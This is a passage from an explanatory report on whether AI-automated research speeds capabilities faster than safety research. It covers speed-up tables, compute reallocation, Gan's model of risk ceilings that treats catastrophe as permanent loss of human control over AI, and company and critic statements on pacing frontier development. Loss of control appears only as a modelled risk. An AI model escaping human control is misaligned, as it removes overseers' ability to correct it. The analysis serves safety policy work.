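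Safety research therefore contains both the largest and the smallest of these gains. The table shows the overall speed-up for different mixes, assuming short studies become 9.15 times faster in both fields. "Independent" means separate teams work on unrelated studies, so the figure is the average of their speed-ups. "In sequence" means each study depends on the previous one's result, so the waiting times add up.

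| Share of time previously spent on short studies | Safety, independent | Safety, in sequence | Capabilities, independent | Capabilities, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 |

A safety programme that spent 80 percent of its time on short studies would speed up more than a capabilities programme that spent 50 percent, and the capabilities programme would speed up more if the percentages were swapped. If both have the same mix, the difference in speedup is fairly small when studies are independent and larger when they depend on one another. That dependence matters for decisions such as whether to release a model, because a company may have hundreds of quick interpretability results and still be waiting for one audit.

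Another reason to expect a large gain for safety research is that its main constraint seems to be a shortage of people. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, whereas many capabilities researchers say they are waiting for compute. If both are right, cheap AI labour would remove the main obstacle in safety research but only a lesser one in capabilities research.

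#### Sharing out chips and agents

A company can also change the balance by moving compute between the two kinds of research. Suppose it uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety research. Suppose also that Greenblatt's formula, in which progress rises with experiment compute to the power 0.45, applies to both. If the company moves a tenth of the capabilities compute to safety, safety compute doubles and safety research speeds up by 37 percent (2^0.45 = 1.37), while capabilities research slows by about 5 percent (0.9^0.45 = 0.95).

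However, extra chips would do little to shorten the ten-week study, because they don't make participants or auditors faster. The formula describes improvements in algorithms, and nobody has shown that it also holds for safety research.

AI agents are easier to reassign than people. A specialist in training methods may need months to become useful in interpretability and may not want to change fields, but a company can give an agent a different task at once. OpenAI uses this point to argue for automation, saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. But a company can just as easily move its agents from safety to capabilities when a competitor releases a better model.

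### Less time to test each model

Faster progress also shortens the time between model releases. Suppose a company used to release a new model every 26 weeks. The table shows how many safety studies it could run on each model, one after another, first with human labour and then with labour that is ten times faster.

| Time between models | Labour | Ten-week studies | Interpretability studies with one-hour runs |
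|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | Human | 2.6 | 45 |
| 13 weeks | Ten times faster | 1.6 | 206 |
| 6.5 weeks | Ten times faster | 0.8 | 103 |

When a company releases models twice as often, researchers can do more than four times as many short studies on each model, but fewer long ones. When it releases them four times as often, the next model comes out before researchers finish the first long study.

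AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, warns that faster AI research could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test ways to reduce them. The institute also notes that progress could slow instead. But in March 2025, before agents did much of the research, AISI had already written that the gap between capabilities and measures to reduce their risks was growing fast.

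Old results can still be useful when a new model arrives. If two models are similar, a study of one can help researchers make the other safer, and a well-designed test may work on both. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models several times larger. But the failure of one method on Sonnet 4 suggests that researchers can't rely on this and have to repeat important studies on each new model.

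### A model of risk ceilings and development deadlines

If safety research is slower than capabilities research, companies could delay new models until it catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how long catching up would take. In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, will never exceed a certain level. The regulator also promises that no advance in capability will come more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

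The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Without regulation, this takes 18 months. Companies divide their compute, which doubles every six months, between customers, capabilities research and safety research. The monthly risk is

risk = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is the amount of safety knowledge. Slower progress reduces the monthly danger from these steps but adds months of danger from models in use. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the risk.

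The stock of knowledge grows each month by

a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and a is that research's productivity compared with Gan's central assumption. At the usual share of 5 percent, one month of research removes about 8 percent of all later risk. If all the compute goes to safety, a 20-fold increase, knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

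The strongest model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge. To bring its risk below the ceiling, S has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. Even with all compute on safety and a equal to 1, this takes 17.2 months. The 18 months of normal development and the permitted year of delay give 30 months, so a must be at least

17.2 / 30 = 0.57

Below that productivity, no rule can satisfy both promises. A practical rule must also leave some compute for building the models. Gan's main proposal is to spend up to a year only on safety research and then develop the models at the original pace. Compute quadruples during that year, so the original pace then takes only 12.5 percent of the available compute instead of 50 percent, and much of the rest can go to safety.

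| Policy | Lowest a at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe if a = 1 | Customers' loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5% of compute on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

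The loss is the fall in the value of AI services. The second policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if a is only 0.69, and customers get nothing until month 30.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have given medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would not change the required productivity, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. Gan also chose the rate of learning to match the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the model assumes the regulator knows the monthly risk, which nobody can measure either.

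The basic scenario is also pessimistic about automated safety research. In it, capabilities research becomes 28 times faster over the 18 months, because compute grows and stronger models are better researchers, while safety research does not speed up unless it gets a larger share of compute. Anthropic's two experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic for problems with a score, though it may be about right for studies that mostly consist of waiting.

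The delay depends heavily on productivity. A company that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling finishes 12 months late when a is 1, 25 months late when a is 0.5 and 52 months late when a is 0.25. One of the rules that Gan tests limits capabilities research to 7.7 percent of compute. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models without learning anything.

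In the model's basic scenario, a year's pause for safety research works best at the start, because what researchers learn early protects every later AI model. But if better AI models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end, the best pause starts in month nine. The second scenario fits safety studies that need a frontier model, since researchers cannot do them in advance.

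### What the companies say about slowing down

Leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI now say that capabilities progress may have to slow to give safety work time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that prevention "has time to keep up". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. Such evaluators might shorten audits, because they would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived.

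OpenAI wrote in September that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, and said that companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that laboratories may need to slow down when they can no longer show with confidence that their systems are safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Pachocki also credited recent advances in alignment with making GPT-6 Astra better aligned than the model before it, but said more were needed to keep up with model development.

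Slowing one model may not slow research, since most of the chips that OpenAI freed by restricting Astra went to other models. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to restricted compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this reallocation happened inside a company that wanted its restriction to work. In Gan's model, a pause protects people mainly if the freed compute goes to safety research, and safety knowledge grows at only half its usual rate if all of that compute goes to customers.

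Companies are unlikely to slow down much on their own while competitors continue, which may be why employees have appealed to governments. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Experts at the workshop behind CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration in AI research was, but the report recommends preparing for one.

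Others think the companies' proposals fall far short. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI that far exceeds human ability. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while countries negotiate.

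Much of this disagreement is about how many safety studies must be done one after another. With fast agents, each of the ten-week studies takes 8.2 weeks, so a year's delay leaves time for six in sequence. That is enough if the unsolved problems need only six rounds, but 30 rounds would take nearly five years, however many agents researchers have, unless they find a way to shorten the waiting.
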